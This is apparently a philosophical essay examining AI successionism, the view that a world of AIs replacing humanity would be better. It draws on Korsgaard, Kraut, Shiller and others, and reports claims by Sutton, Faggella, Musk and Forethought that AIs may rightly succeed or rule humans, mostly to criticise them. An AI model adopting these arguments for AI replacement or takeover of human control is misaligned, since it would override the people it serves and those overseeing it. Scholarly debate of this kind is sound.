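Zimmerman speaks of what there is a requirement to favour, so we might say that World A is better only if everyone is required to prefer it. This removes the contradiction, but it also implies that World A is not better if even one human being may prefer World H. That would defeat successionism so quickly that we should be suspicious. A mother may surely prefer that her own child survive a shipwreck rather than five strangers, yet it might still be better if the five survived.

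One response is to deny that partial preferences such as Sam's are fitting. Howard counts Jonas Olson among those who take this view. In *Fitting Attitude Analyses of Value and the Partiality Challenge*, Olson goes back to Ewing, who noticed the problem early, and develops a reply inspired by Brentano. On this kind of view, Sam's preference may be understandable, or even part of being a good friend, without being a fitting response to the two escapes. Howard thinks this is harsh on Sam. It also weakens the link between fitting attitudes and the attitudes people ought to have, and that link was one of the attractions of the analysis.

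Oddie (2014), in *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally*, describes a case that makes the denial look even harsher. Erin grew up beside some wetlands and loves the egrets there. She gives up a well-paid job at a hedge fund to stop a development that would destroy them. Tammy, on the other side of the world, sells real estate and sends her spare money to protect the takahe, a New Zealand bird with only about two hundred left. Suppose saving the takahe would add more value to the world than saving the wetlands, since egrets have plenty of other habitat. If everyone ought to prefer the better outcome, Erin ought to prefer the success of the takahe project to that of her own. She should presumably go back to the hedge fund, which is behind the development, and send her earnings to New Zealand, a conclusion Oddie finds absurd.

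He considers three ways out. The first, from Wlodek Rabinowicz, allows several permissible orderings of outcomes. One outcome is better than another only if we ought to prefer it, which means that every permissible ordering ranks it higher. If some permissible orderings rank World A higher and others World H, neither is better, and they may be on a par, as the cinema and the zoo were for Rabenberg. This suits cases in which the values themselves leave room for choice, but not the shipwreck, where the mother's preference seems permissible although the other outcome is better.

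Oddie's second suggestion is that value has something like distance and perspective. A nearby hill can look bigger than a distant mountain, and it is no mistake for it to look that way from where we stand. Similarly, Erin is close to her egrets and human beings are close to World H, so their preferences might fit how the values appear to them even if World A were better. If so, we can't tell which world is better from what a particular person fittingly prefers without first correcting for that person's perspective.

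Zimmerman's third suggestion is that properties, not states of affairs, are ultimately what have value. On one version of this view, Sam's and Steven's friends could share a preference for being someone whose friend escapes, although it leads them to hope for different outcomes. Humans and AIs might likewise share a preference for belonging to a kind that survives. They would all be responding fittingly to the same value. But that value would not make either world better than the other, because it would not belong to worlds.

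McHugh and Way try to keep the ranking by limiting whose preferences count. They call a preference idiosyncratically fitting if it is fitting for some agents but not for all. An agent is neutral between two outcomes if no preference between them is idiosyncratically fitting for that agent. On their account, one outcome is better than another if and only if it is fitting for a neutral agent to prefer it. Sam is not neutral between the two escapes, so his preference doesn't make Sarah's escape better.

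Howard objects that a bias does not disappear when everybody has it. Suppose that Sam, Sarah and Steven are the only people in the universe, and that all three, including Steven, are friends of Sarah. It is then fitting for everyone to prefer her escape to Steven's. McHugh and Way's definition now implies that Sam is a neutral agent and that Sarah's escape is better than Steven's, even though the only thing that has changed is how many friends she has.

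This objection is important for comparing World A and World H. Suppose humans are now the only agents who can prefer one world to the other, and it is fitting for every human to prefer World H because it is ours. By the definition, that preference is neutral, so World H is better. If engineers then built one AI for which the preference was not fitting, the preference would no longer be neutral, and World H might no longer be better. But building one AI should not change which of two possible worlds is better.

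The obvious repair is to count all possible agents, not just actual ones. Howard replies that there could be someone so charismatic that every possible agent would fittingly be her friend, and her escape would still be no better than anyone else's. This may refute the repaired definition in general, but it doesn't help the defender of World H much, because there could easily be agents with no special tie to humanity, such as AIs or creatures from another planet. Once we count them, a preference for World H that rests on a special tie to humanity is not neutral.

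Howard thinks whether a preference is impartial depends on the person's grounds for it, not on how many people share it. He cites Bernard Williams, who held that "it's me" can never by itself be a morally comprehensible reason. A person who prefers World H because *we* survive in it has a partial reason, but one who prefers it because it contains more love, or more varied kinds of life, has an impartial reason, since she can state it without saying "we" or "our". She may be wrong about what the worlds contain, but being human does not disqualify her. Howard thinks philosophers who analyse value in terms of reasons can draw this distinction more easily than those who start from fittingness, because they already recognise reasons that belong to one person and not to another. They have more trouble with the demon and the saucers, though, since a threat also gives a reason.

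Either approach gives the successionist less support than the original formula seemed to. If the better world is the one everyone ought to prefer, a single fitting preference for World H is enough to show that World A is not better. If it is only the one an impartial observer ought to prefer, World A may well be better, but this does not show that a human being who prefers World H is making a mistake, just as Sam makes no mistake in hoping that Sarah escapes.

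A successionist can reply that loyalty to humanity is not much like friendship. Sam knows Sarah, but nobody is friends with a species, and a preference for one's own kind can be as unfitting as a preference for one's own race. The reply has some force if World A comes about because people freely stop having children. No living person then loses a friend, and the human beings who would have lived in World H are strangers who never come to exist. But people also care about their languages, their music and the families they had hoped to have, and preferring a future that contains these is not obviously unfitting. To show that it is unfitting, the successionist would have to argue against those attachments directly rather than assert that World A is plainly better.

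One can also favour something for someone's sake. Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguishes what is good, period, from what is good for someone, and gives both a fitting-attitude analysis. A person who prefers World H for the sake of human beings might be responding correctly to what is good for human beings, even if an impartial observer ought to prefer World A.

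## For whom a world of AIs would be better

Philosophers who doubt that anything is just plain good usually accept that things can be good or bad for someone. If they are right, a successionist who calls World A better has to say for whom it is better.

In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), Richard Kraut argues that talk of plain goodness, which he calls "absolute" goodness, makes sense but that nothing has the property. According to Arpaly's (2013) review of the book, which has the same title, he compares plain goodness to phlogiston, which chemists turned out not to need to explain burning. Kraut thinks that we can likewise explain our reasons for acting by what is good for someone or good of its kind, without appealing to plain goodness.

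### Counting a pain twice

Kraut's best-known argument concerns things that seem both bad for a person and plainly bad, such as the pain of an illness caused by smoking. The pain is bad for the smoker, which gives her a reason to stop. Suppose this counts 10 points against smoking. If the pain were also plainly bad, that should add more points, perhaps another 10. But nobody deciding whether to quit reasons like that. Kraut calls it double counting, because it gives the pain more disvalue than it has. He concludes that plain goodness and badness never give anyone a reason to do anything, and that the best explanation is that nothing is plainly good or bad.

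Cosker-Rowland agrees that we shouldn't count the pain twice but explains this differently. The fact that smoking leads to pain makes it both bad for the smoker and simply bad. That fact is the smoker's reason to stop, and to call smoking "bad for you" or "bad" is only to say that she has such a reason. Derek Parfit's example is a medicine that is the safest, the most effective and the best. A patient has two reasons to take it, not three, because "the best" just sums up the other two.

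This reply succeeds. If a property existed only if it added a further reason, nothing would be bad *for* anyone either, since "it's bad for you" adds no reason beyond the pain, the illness and the early death. Arpaly finds a similar difficulty in Kraut's treatment of goodness of a kind. Someone who has already praised a play's characters and dialogue gives no further reason to see it by adding that it is a good play, yet Kraut does not conclude that there are no good plays.

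The better test is whether anything is plainly good without being good for anyone we care about. Cosker-Rowland imagines a rainforest whose survival would benefit only one person, who is evil. We still seem to have a reason to hope it survives, and not for his sake. Kraut also objects that if some things were plainly good, we should sometimes do them even when they are bad for people. Cosker-Rowland answers that we need only have reason to be glad of them. Suppose philosophy made Wittgenstein's life worse and his work did nobody any good. We might still be glad he wrote it, because it was so insightful. This case is hard to judge, since anyone who can appreciate Wittgenstein's insight has probably benefited from it. But the distinction between being glad of something and having to bring it about is useful. A human could be glad that AIs will one day understand the universe better than we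 do without thinking that we ought to make way for them.

Kraut also thinks that believing in plain goodness can make people cold. He describes a mother who teaches her talented son mathematics because she thinks mathematical knowledge is good, period, and never asks whether it is good for him. The same criticism would apply to someone who wanted greater minds to replace humanity without asking whom this would benefit. Arpaly suspects that the mother seems cold only because we expect mothers to be devoted to their children. The same belief would not seem cold if she were proving theorems by herself. *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* also argues that a motive centred on plain goodness need not be impersonal. Even if believing in plain goodness does make people cold, that does not show that the belief is false.

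Kraut does accept some comparisons of worlds. He allows that Moore's beautiful world may be better than the ugly one even if nobody sees either, and suggests that "better" here means that we have overwhelming reason to bring about one rather than the other. On this reading, the test sentence means that we have overwhelming reason to bring about World A. That is intelligible without plain goodness, but the reasons need a basis, which for Kraut is mostly what is good for individuals. He also thinks that beneficence requires us to keep populating the future with human beings, because of the goods that human lives contain. If AIs could have comparable goods, his reasoning might also support making AIs, though not necessarily instead of us.

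### Value that belongs to a creature

Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar position by a different route in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), a book about our obligations to animals. She argues that value is "tethered", which she explains in *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022) as meaning that everything good must be good for someone, and everything important must be important to someone. A review of *Fellow Creatures* illustrates this with coffee, which matters to us, and acorns, which matter to squirrels.

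Moore tried to explain "good for" in terms of "good". He thought that a thing could be good for you only in the sense that it is a good thing and you have it, or that it is good that you have it. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, objects that a carrot would then be as good for a cat as for a rabbit. Carrots are good for rabbits because they meet a rabbit's nutritional needs, and friendship is good for people because it suits something in our nature. If someone asks why it is good that I have friends, the obvious answer is that it's good for me. Korsgaard infers that goodness is a relation between a thing and a creature, not a property of the thing by itself.

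The argument about carrots shows that Moore misunderstood "good for", but it doesn't show that *everything* good is good for someone. A follower of Moore could accept what Korsgaard says about rabbits and still think the rainforest is good, whether or not it is good for anyone.

Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, allows that something could be good absolutely if it were good from everyone's point of view. She uses this to question the claim that human beings matter more than other animals, asking to whom we matter more. To show that we matter more absolutely, someone would have to show that our good matters more even from the animals' own points of view, which is hard to believe. Someone might think World A is better because AIs, being more intelligent, would matter more than we do. They would likewise have to show that the good of AIs matters more even from the point of view of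 human beings.

### Two worlds with numbers

Suppose World H holds 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50, and World A holds 100 billion AIs, each with a welfare of 80. A life with nothing good or bad in it scores 0. The totals are:

- World H: 10 billion × 50 = 500 billion
- World A: 100 billion × 80 = 8 trillion

World A has sixteen times as much total welfare, and more on average too. Unlike in the case of the hundred trillion barely happy AIs, its advantage doesn't come only from having so many inhabitants. Successionists who speak of better lives have roughly this kind of world in mind.

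World A is not better for humans who are alive now. If the AIs replace them suddenly, each loses the 50 units that the rest of her life would have brought. If humanity dies out because people freely choose not to have children, the last generation lives out its years but may lose other things, such as the grandchildren some had hoped for. Nobody goes from 50 to 80, because the AIs and the humans born later each exist in only one of the two worlds.

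Korsgaard describes two worlds with no inhabitants in common. In one, the population suits the available resources, everyone has enough to eat and people tend to respect each other. The other is recognisably ours, with too many people fighting over food, water and jobs. Because no one lives in both, neither world is better for any individual than the other. She says we cannot compare them if we consider them simply as two imaginary worlds.

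Korsgaard thinks we can compare worlds as things to bring about. Someone who creates a world of sentient beings has a duty to make it as good as possible for "whoever gets created", rather than for any particular individual. The uncrowded world is better for whoever gets created, and in her view it is better *because* it is the one the creator ought to choose.

This partly supports the successionist. If nobody existed yet, and a creator had to choose between World H and World A, a life at 80 would be better for whoever got created than a life at 50. The number of AIs would not matter, since a world of ten AIs at 80 would be just as good for its inhabitants. But people already exist. Korsgaard adds that annihilating the crowded world and replacing it with the better one would be better for no one and worse for the many who died early. In *Fellow Creatures* she objects in the same way to remaking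 wild nature so that animals no longer kill each other. Changing animals that much would amount to replacing them with other animals, and she compares it to gentrification, which moves one community out so that another can move in.

Korsgaard's objection about early deaths does not apply if people make AIs instead of having children. A successionist could then say that humanity is in much the same position as the creator, deciding who comes next, and should choose those who will fare best. Korsgaard can reasonably answer that the creator has a duty to do well by whatever beings he creates, just as parents owe a good start to whatever children they have. It doesn't follow that people owe it to anybody to make AIs rather than children.

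To use the numbers, we must also assume that we can measure humans and AIs on one scale. Korsgaard would question this, because she thinks that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. On her view, a dog's life is not worse than ours for lacking music that it could never enjoy, and presumably a human life is not worse than an AI's for lacking pleasures that only an AI could have. Kraut thinks instead that a good human life is better than a good canine life, and that killing a person is worse than killing a mouse because the person has more to lose. By that reasoning, an AI with a much richer life than ours could have more to lose than we do. Arpaly doubts that the principle extends to harms other than death, because if her cat's life is much poorer than hers, taking its toy may be worse than stealing her fifth copy of Aristotle's *Ethics*.

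### Whether existing can be better than never existing

The AIs are the only individuals for whom World A might be better, and they would never have existed in World H. So whether World A is better for them depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing, and philosophers disagree about that.

John Broome is among those who say no. His argument, applied to an AI in World A, is this:

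1. If existing is better for the AI than never existing, then it would have been worse for the AI if it had never existed.
2. But if the AI had never existed, nothing would have been worse for it, since there would have been no such AI.
3. So existing is not better for the AI than never existing.

In *The Value of Existence* (2015), Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that existing can be better for someone than never existing, but deny that never existing would then have been worse for them. They analyse "better for" in terms of what someone who cared about a person, such as a guardian angel, ought to prefer for that person's sake. If an AI exists and its life goes well, someone who cares about it can be glad, for its sake, that it exists, so World A is better for it than World H. This comparison would not be true in World H, because the AI would never have existed and there would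 be nobody to compare the two worlds for.

Their answer explains why people can sensibly be thankful to be alive. But it helps a successionist less than it first seems, because if we stay in World H, nobody is worse off than they would have been in World A, except any actual humans for whom A would have been better. The AIs are not worse off, because they never exist. The successionist can say only that if we bring about World A, it will contain 100 billion beings for whom this was the better outcome.

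Some philosophers go further and assign zero welfare to anyone in a world where they never exist, so on their view each AI gains 80 units by existing. This simplifies the arithmetic, but having no welfare is different from having zero welfare. A stone has no welfare, yet it isn't in the same condition as someone whose life contains nothing good or bad.

Parfit suggested that bringing someone into existence can be good for them without being better for them than the alternative. Rabenberg, who denies that any outcome is good for anyone, would reject this compromise. Even if we accept it, World A would be good for the AIs but not *better* for them, and the test sentence uses the word "better".

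Even if existing can benefit someone, we may have no reason to provide that benefit. Many people believe that if a child would be miserable, that is a reason not to have it, but if a child would be happy, that is no reason to have it. If this asymmetry holds for AIs, the 80 units each would receive give us no reason to make them. Jeff McMahan has argued against the asymmetry. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, examines what she considers his two most compelling arguments and concludes that they don't quite succeed.

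David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Mogensen reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Benatar also thinks it would be better if there were "no more conscious life" of any kind. His view therefore may not favour World A, which has no humans in it, because he would presumably object to 100 billion conscious AIs as well.

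### Adding up what is good for each

Two of Thomson's critics, Richard Arneson and Nicholas Sturgeon, think consequentialists can do without plain goodness. According to Almotahari and Hosein, they say consequentialists can easily state and defend their theory if we let them add up gains and losses to different people. To rank two worlds, we work out how much better or worse one is for each individual, then add up the gains and subtract the losses, without using the idea of being good, full stop.

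The result for World A depends on whether existing counts as a benefit:

| How humanity ends | If existing counts as a benefit | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion living humans die suddenly | 8 trillion − 500 billion = 7.5 trillion in favour of World A | 500 billion against World A |
| 10 billion future humans are never born | 8 trillion − 500 billion = 7.5 trillion in favour of World A | 0, apart from what the last generation loses or gains |

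So adding does not by itself rescue the successionist's ranking. If existing is no benefit, the AIs' 8 trillion units never enter the sum.

Other philosophers object to adding up harms across people at all. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined a choice between saving one person, David, and saving five others. If you asked David to accept death because five deaths are worse than one, Taurek thought, David might well ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is far worse for him than theirs would be, each of the five could say the same about theirs, and no one suffers all five deaths. Taurek would have tossed a coin to give all six an equal chance.

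Korsgaard, who thinks Taurek was right, gives an example with smaller stakes. Adam and Bella each get 6 units of happiness from some chocolate. If we move some of it from Adam to Bella, who enjoys it more, he drops to 5 and she rises to 9, so the total goes from 12 to 14. The change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and there is no Adam-plus-Bella for whom it is better. The same goes for World A's 8 trillion.

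Arneson and Sturgeon can say that an outcome is better for people overall without meaning that any one person enjoys the total. They still have to explain why the total should matter. Their best evidence is the rescue, where most people would save the five without tossing a coin. Foot, who explained such choices by benevolence, would have done the same.

Korsgaard answers that we owe rescue to each person separately, so we don't owe anyone the largest possible number of rescues. She gives a better example when she says we should save one person's life rather than give pieces of chocolate to thousands. We can judge this by comparing what each person stands to lose, without adding anything up. Most people seem to think both that five lives count for more than one and that no number of chocolates outweighs a life. If they are right, numbers sometimes matter, but a larger total isn't always better.

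World A also differs from the rescue because the five people already exist, and each will die if you save David. If we keep World H, there are no AIs for anything to happen to. Someone can therefore believe in saving the greater number and still deny that 100 billion possible AIs have any claim to weigh against those of the living humans who would lose if we chose World A.

### What "better overall" asks of people

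Suppose World A *would* be better for people and AIs overall. Almotahari and Hosein argue that this kind of betterness would not have the authority that plain goodness was supposed to have. That authority came from the thought, familiar from Foot, that it is never right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one.

Suppose you are in a boat with four starving people who will survive only if you give up your life, perhaps by letting them eat you. Even granting that this would be better for the group, there is nothing odd in saying that you do not have to do it. If saving the four instead required you to kill a sixth person, there would be nothing odd in saying that you must not. Almotahari and Hosein think the same holds when the group is everybody. What benefits people overall is relevant, but it does not settle what anyone must do.

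A consequentialist might answer that you are required to give up your life, however natural it feels to refuse. That view is consistent, but it needs an argument, and the consequentialist can no longer argue that refusing means preferring the worse outcome to the better one. Like the passenger in the boat, a human being asked to make way for World A can admit that it would be better overall and still refuse. Her case is stronger than the passenger's, because four people die if he refuses, whereas her refusal means that some AIs are never created.

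### Whether an AI has a good

All of this assumes that things can be good for AIs. People say regular oiling is good for a tractor, but they don't think they owe it to the tractor. Sagoff reports in *Animal Liberation & Env Ethics* that Peter Singer explained a tree's "interest" in water the same way. The tree needs water to grow properly, as a car needs oil to run properly, but only a being with experiences has interests in the full sense.

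On Korsgaard's account, a thing has a functional good if some conditions help it do what it is for. A whetstone is good for a knife and oil is good for a tractor, but only from the point of view of people who want to cut things or plough fields. An animal is different because its function is to keep itself going, and it does so by perceiving the world as attractive or threatening. A hungry dog wants and enjoys the food that keeps it alive, so it has what Korsgaard calls a final good, the kind that matters morally.

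On Korsgaard's account, things can be good or bad for an AI only if it has a conscious point of view from which they seem good or bad to it, in addition to working parts and a task. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low looks after itself to some extent, and Korsgaard notes that engineers are getting better at building such machines. But she would want to know whether the robot finds the low battery unpleasant.

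Not everyone thinks that a being must be conscious to have interests. *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* describes a dispute about whether having interests means having desires or, more broadly, having a good or a well-being. On the broader view, many living things that aren't conscious have interests. Its defenders usually exclude machines because they think machines have no ends of their own. That is less plausible for AI agents that make and revise plans than it is for tractors. An AI's makers may have given it its ends, but natural selection gave animals many of theirs, and we still think a hungry dog's desire for food is its own.

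In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, meaning able to set and pursue goals in a sophisticated way, and that either might be enough for their welfare to matter. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that, on many leading theories of mind and welfare, some existing systems have wellbeing, and that an AI could have it without being conscious.

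The view that desires are enough for welfare makes welfare suspiciously easy to produce. Suppose that engineers build 100 billion simple agents whose only strong desire is that a certain light stay on, and then leave the light on. If satisfied desires are enough to fare well, even without any feeling, this might be a world of 100 billion excellent lives. Few successionists hope for such a world, and most people would say that nothing in it is going well for anyone. Even a defender of the view would probably require richer desires, but would then have to explain why richness matters if nobody experiences it.

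Even if things can be good for AIs, it does not follow that we should care about what is good for them. Arpaly asks why it is good that persons flourish when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does. Korsgaard can answer that persons, unlike crabgrass, have a point of view. If that answer is right, whether we should care about what is good for an AI depends on whether it has a point of view. An AI's own statements about its feelings are weak evidence that it does, because it may have learned to make them from the writings of people who have feelings.

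We may also be unsure how many AIs there are to benefit. Korsgaard thinks that how much things can matter to an animal depends partly on how unified its self is over time. A single AI model can run thousands of conversations at once, with no memory shared between them. Counting each conversation as a separate subject gives a very different total from counting the model once.

If nothing is good for the AIs, World A is better for none of them and its total welfare is 0 rather than 8 trillion. Suppose there is 1 chance in 16 that each AI has a welfare of 80, and otherwise none of them has any welfare. World A's expected total is then 8 trillion ÷ 16, or 500 billion, the same as World H's. At any higher probability, a person who ranks worlds by expected total welfare, and who counts existing as a benefit, must prefer World A. At 1 chance in 10, for instance, she must prefer it despite 9 chances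 in 10 that it would contain nobody for whom anything could be good.

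## What successionists claim and what survives

Shiller sets aside the doubt about whether anything can be good for an AI. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to fall in love. He also assumes that the makers could leave out the faults that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. He allows that a sceptic may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of these assumptions. Few successionists state their assumptions so explicitly, and his paper comes closest to a full defence of the test sentence.

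### Shiller's case for replacement

The argument relies on what Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. In outline it runs:

1. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
2. We will be able to make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives and use fewer resources.
3. Making them instead of having human children would not cost us much.
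4. So we should let humanity die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller's conclusion is gentler than it sounds. He rules out forcing replacement on people now alive, and imagines each generation being smaller than the one before, with the last humans living in the company of their artificial progeny. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but leaves open whether it is a duty. He would also accept a few small communities of humans for the sake of diversity, and that outcome would be neither World H nor exactly World A.

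Shiller writes of "a significantly better world" in his abstract, but he doesn't rank worlds in any of the four steps of his argument. "Better" in the second step means better for those who live the lives. Geach and Thomson don't object to that use, so Shiller could replace "a better world" with "a world whose inhabitants have better lives" without losing anything his argument needs.

The first step is much easier to doubt. Shiller supports it by comparing it with the principle that we should not benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Most people accept this principle, and think it wrong to keep heating the climate for our own gain even if the people who will suffer would never have existed had we stopped. Shiller then argues that no clear line separates the two principles. Which people will exist depends on what we do, so a ban on lowering future well-being must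 be a ban on choosing the lower overall level, rather than on making particular people worse off. If we may not choose the lower level, we should expect to have to choose the higher.

But another possible explanation of the climate case is that each generation holds the earth in trust and may not use up more than its share. Someone born into a plundered world may be glad to be alive and still have a complaint against those who plundered it. This rule of justice doesn't require anyone to pick the heirs who would get the most out of the inheritance, just as a guardian who must not spend a child's money has no duty to find another child who would enjoy it more.

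Shiller also argues that most large policies both harm and benefit later generations, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. A rule about fair shares avoids this problem because it concerns what a generation leaves behind overall. It therefore seems possible to accept the principle about harm and reject the one about benefit, which the case for replacement requires.

The third step depends on how much the end of humanity would harm the people who see it coming. Shiller grants that we would like there always to be human beings, but thinks we can find no weighty justification for this preference. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making AIs could even benefit us by making our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. If he is right, people have a reason to make AIs, but not a reason to stop having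 children.

### Heirs, torches and bootloaders

Other successionists rely more on imagery. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children, who will one day seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, fade away. A mother who is glad that her daughter will outlive and outdo her is glad for her daughter's sake, not because she ranks one world above another. People who feel like parents towards AIs might be glad for the AIs' sake in the same way. But the comparison can't show that anyone ought to feel that way, and even devoted parents seldom hope that one child will replace the rest of the family.

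Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, suggests in *The future of AI* that we see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and greet it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons to think succession is inevitable: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power.

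Even if all four are true, they show only that something like World A is coming. Inevitability can make resistance pointless, but it doesn't make an outcome welcome. The sun will inevitably burn out, and nobody thinks we should be proud of that. Calling AI the "next step" adds little, since a later stage may be worse than an earlier one. Moore himself criticised Herbert Spencer for moving from "more evolved" to "better". So the successionists' inference fails whether or not anything is plainly good.

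According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, and suggested that they might eventually assert their place as our successors. If AIs have interests, the first claim may well be true, and it doesn't require ranking worlds. But it supports freeing AIs that exist, which doesn't require humans to die out, just as abolishing human slavery didn't require slaveholders' families to die out. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, and that seems to describe a world that contains both.

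Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done most to popularise the idea of a "worthy successor". In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast, he says the series asks what comes after man and how we should define and create such a successor. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised on the subject in New York. He compared consciousness to a flame that humanity now carries, and asked whether we should hand it on if AIs could spread it much further, with experiences of bliss and forms of moral value we could never imagine. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to mean that humanity has a moral duty to create a superior species and then make way for it. The Trajectory's podcast page on the astronomer Martin Rees says that the true tragedy would be to squander the chance of "a vastly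 more diverse and potent future", not to lose our species.

Bliss could be good for the AIs that felt it. The rest is hard to understand except as a claim about plain goodness, because diversity, potency and undreamt-of forms of value needn't be good *for* anyone. Thomson's question about what property the speaker has in mind is especially hard to answer here. Moore could at least cite love and beauty as examples, but someone who recommends a form of value that no human can conceive has no example to give, and humans couldn't tell whether World A would contain it.

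*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reproduces a post from October 2026 in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. Many readers understood Musk to be endorsing the replacement of our species.

"Bootloader" illustrates Geach's point well. Like "hygrometer", it names a thing by its function, so anyone who knows what the word means knows what a good one does. "Torch" and "stepping stone" work in the same way. A stepping stone has served its purpose when people have crossed it and left it behind. If we accept such a noun for humanity, we also accept its standard, and our disappearance looks like success. But calling someone by such a noun doesn't give her the function. My neighbour has no duty to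 hold the door just because I call her a doorstop. Musk would need to show that starting up machines is what human beings are *for*, and our ability to do it doesn't show this.

Some successionists mean that our successors would have better minds or better characters. These claims make sense on Thomson's account, and they may be true. But being better in some respect doesn't entitle anyone to what others have, just as a better chess player has no right to a weaker player's house. Vox reports that successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors and conclude that it would be wrong to keep them down. Moral superiority is a strange reason for replacing people against their will, since beings more just and generous than we are would presumably refuse to do it.

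A few similar views are easy to confuse with these. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He disclaims loyalty to biology without ranking any outcome as better than another. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists reject AI successionism but hope to become digital beings themselves, for example by uploading their minds. If a person could survive uploading, which philosophers dispute, an all-digital future might be better *for her*, and nobody would need to call it better full stop.

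Others want AIs to take control while human beings live on. Forethought argues that AIs will make much better decisions than we do on many important subjects, and that locking in roughly current values "likely misses out on almost all possible value". Being better at deciding is one of Thomson's ways of being good, but "almost all possible value" suggests the kind of total Moore believed in. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI lab who expects AIs to rule. His greatest fear is that everyone might die, and when he calls AI rule "much better" than that, he evidently means better for us.

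| Source | Claim | What "better" comes to | Does the attributive argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | AIs could have better lives than humans | Better for those who live them | No |
| Danaher | Artificial offspring could give our lives more meaning | Better for us | No |
| Moravec | AIs are humanity's children | Good for those we care about | No |
| Sutton | AI is the universe's next step | A later stage, with no ranking | No, but later need not be better |
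| Sutton, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute report | We must not treat powerful AIs as slaves | A duty that needs no ranking | No |
| Faggella | AIs could spread consciousness and new forms of value | Plainly better, apart from the bliss | Yes |
| The Trajectory, on Rees | The future could be more diverse and potent | Plainly better | Yes |
| Musk, quoted by Torres | Spreading superintelligence is success for a bootloader | Good as a bootloader | Yes, since the noun supplies the standard |
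| Forethought | AIs decide better, and current values miss most possible value | Better at deciding, and plainly better | Only to the second part |

This imagery may appeal to people for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that ideas that present our replacement as something other than a catastrophe relieve the pain. That is plausible, but a comforting belief can still be true, and many people also find it comforting to believe that humanity is irreplaceable.

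### The claim without the word "good"

A successionist who has read Geach can stop talking about better worlds and say this:

> There is most reason to bring about World A.

The examples of tennis players and torturers don't count against this sentence. Kraut, who thinks that nothing is plainly good, allows such comparisons. If Cosker-Rowland is right that being plainly good means giving everyone reason to favour it, the new sentence means much the same as the old one.

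The rewording makes explicit that a reason is always a reason for somebody, which the word "better" obscures. Suppose R(x, A) means "x has most reason to bring about World A", and R(x, H) means the same for World H. If V(A) > V(H), Moore's principle that everyone ought to produce the most good implies R(x, A) for *every* x who can choose between them. Without that ranking, R(x, A) might be true when x is an AI and R(x, H) true when x is a human being. These two claims are consistent with each other, unlike opposite rankings of the worlds by Moore's standard.

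Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it applies to everyone alike, and agent-relative if it depends on who is acting. If a child is drowning, anyone has a reason to help, and you have a further reason if she is your daughter. A successionist needs agent-neutral reasons to prefer World A that are stronger than all the agent-relative reasons human beings have for preferring World H.

It is also unclear who is supposed to act on these reasons. Shiller speaks of what we should do "as a species", but our species has never made a collective decision. One couple's decision about whether to have a baby will not determine whether World A or World H comes about. Shiller appeals to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, but that is advice for people who already want a child. Suppose a couple could either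 raise a child or pay a clinic the same amount to help strangers have a happier one. Hardly anyone thinks the couple have most reason to pay the clinic and stay childless. The case of AI is similar, because an AI would not be the couple's child either.

Governments and large companies can do more to determine which world comes about. But a government holds its powers on behalf of its citizens, and would need their agreement before spending their resources on replacing them. A company has even less authority to make the decision for everyone else. These objections concern who decides and how, and they apply whatever reasons favour World A.

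The most promising of those reasons is that the AIs' lives would go well for them. Many people doubt that the happiness a being would have is a reason to create it. If it is, it is a reason to have happy AIs *as well as* human beings, and it supports having AIs *instead* only if there isn't room for both. Shiller argues that there isn't, because humans need so much land, food and energy. But that depends on how much is available. If humans used a thousandth of all the resources within reach, giving their share to the AIs would increase the number of AIs by only about a tenth of one per cent. Even a modest reason to keep humanity would outweigh so small a gain. Shiller is willing to preserve a few human communities, which suggests that he would not find this absurd.

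Torres doubts that such an arrangement would last, arguing that posthuman beings would find us useless and in the way. That may be true, but a prediction about what powerful beings would do to us gives no one a reason to help them do it.

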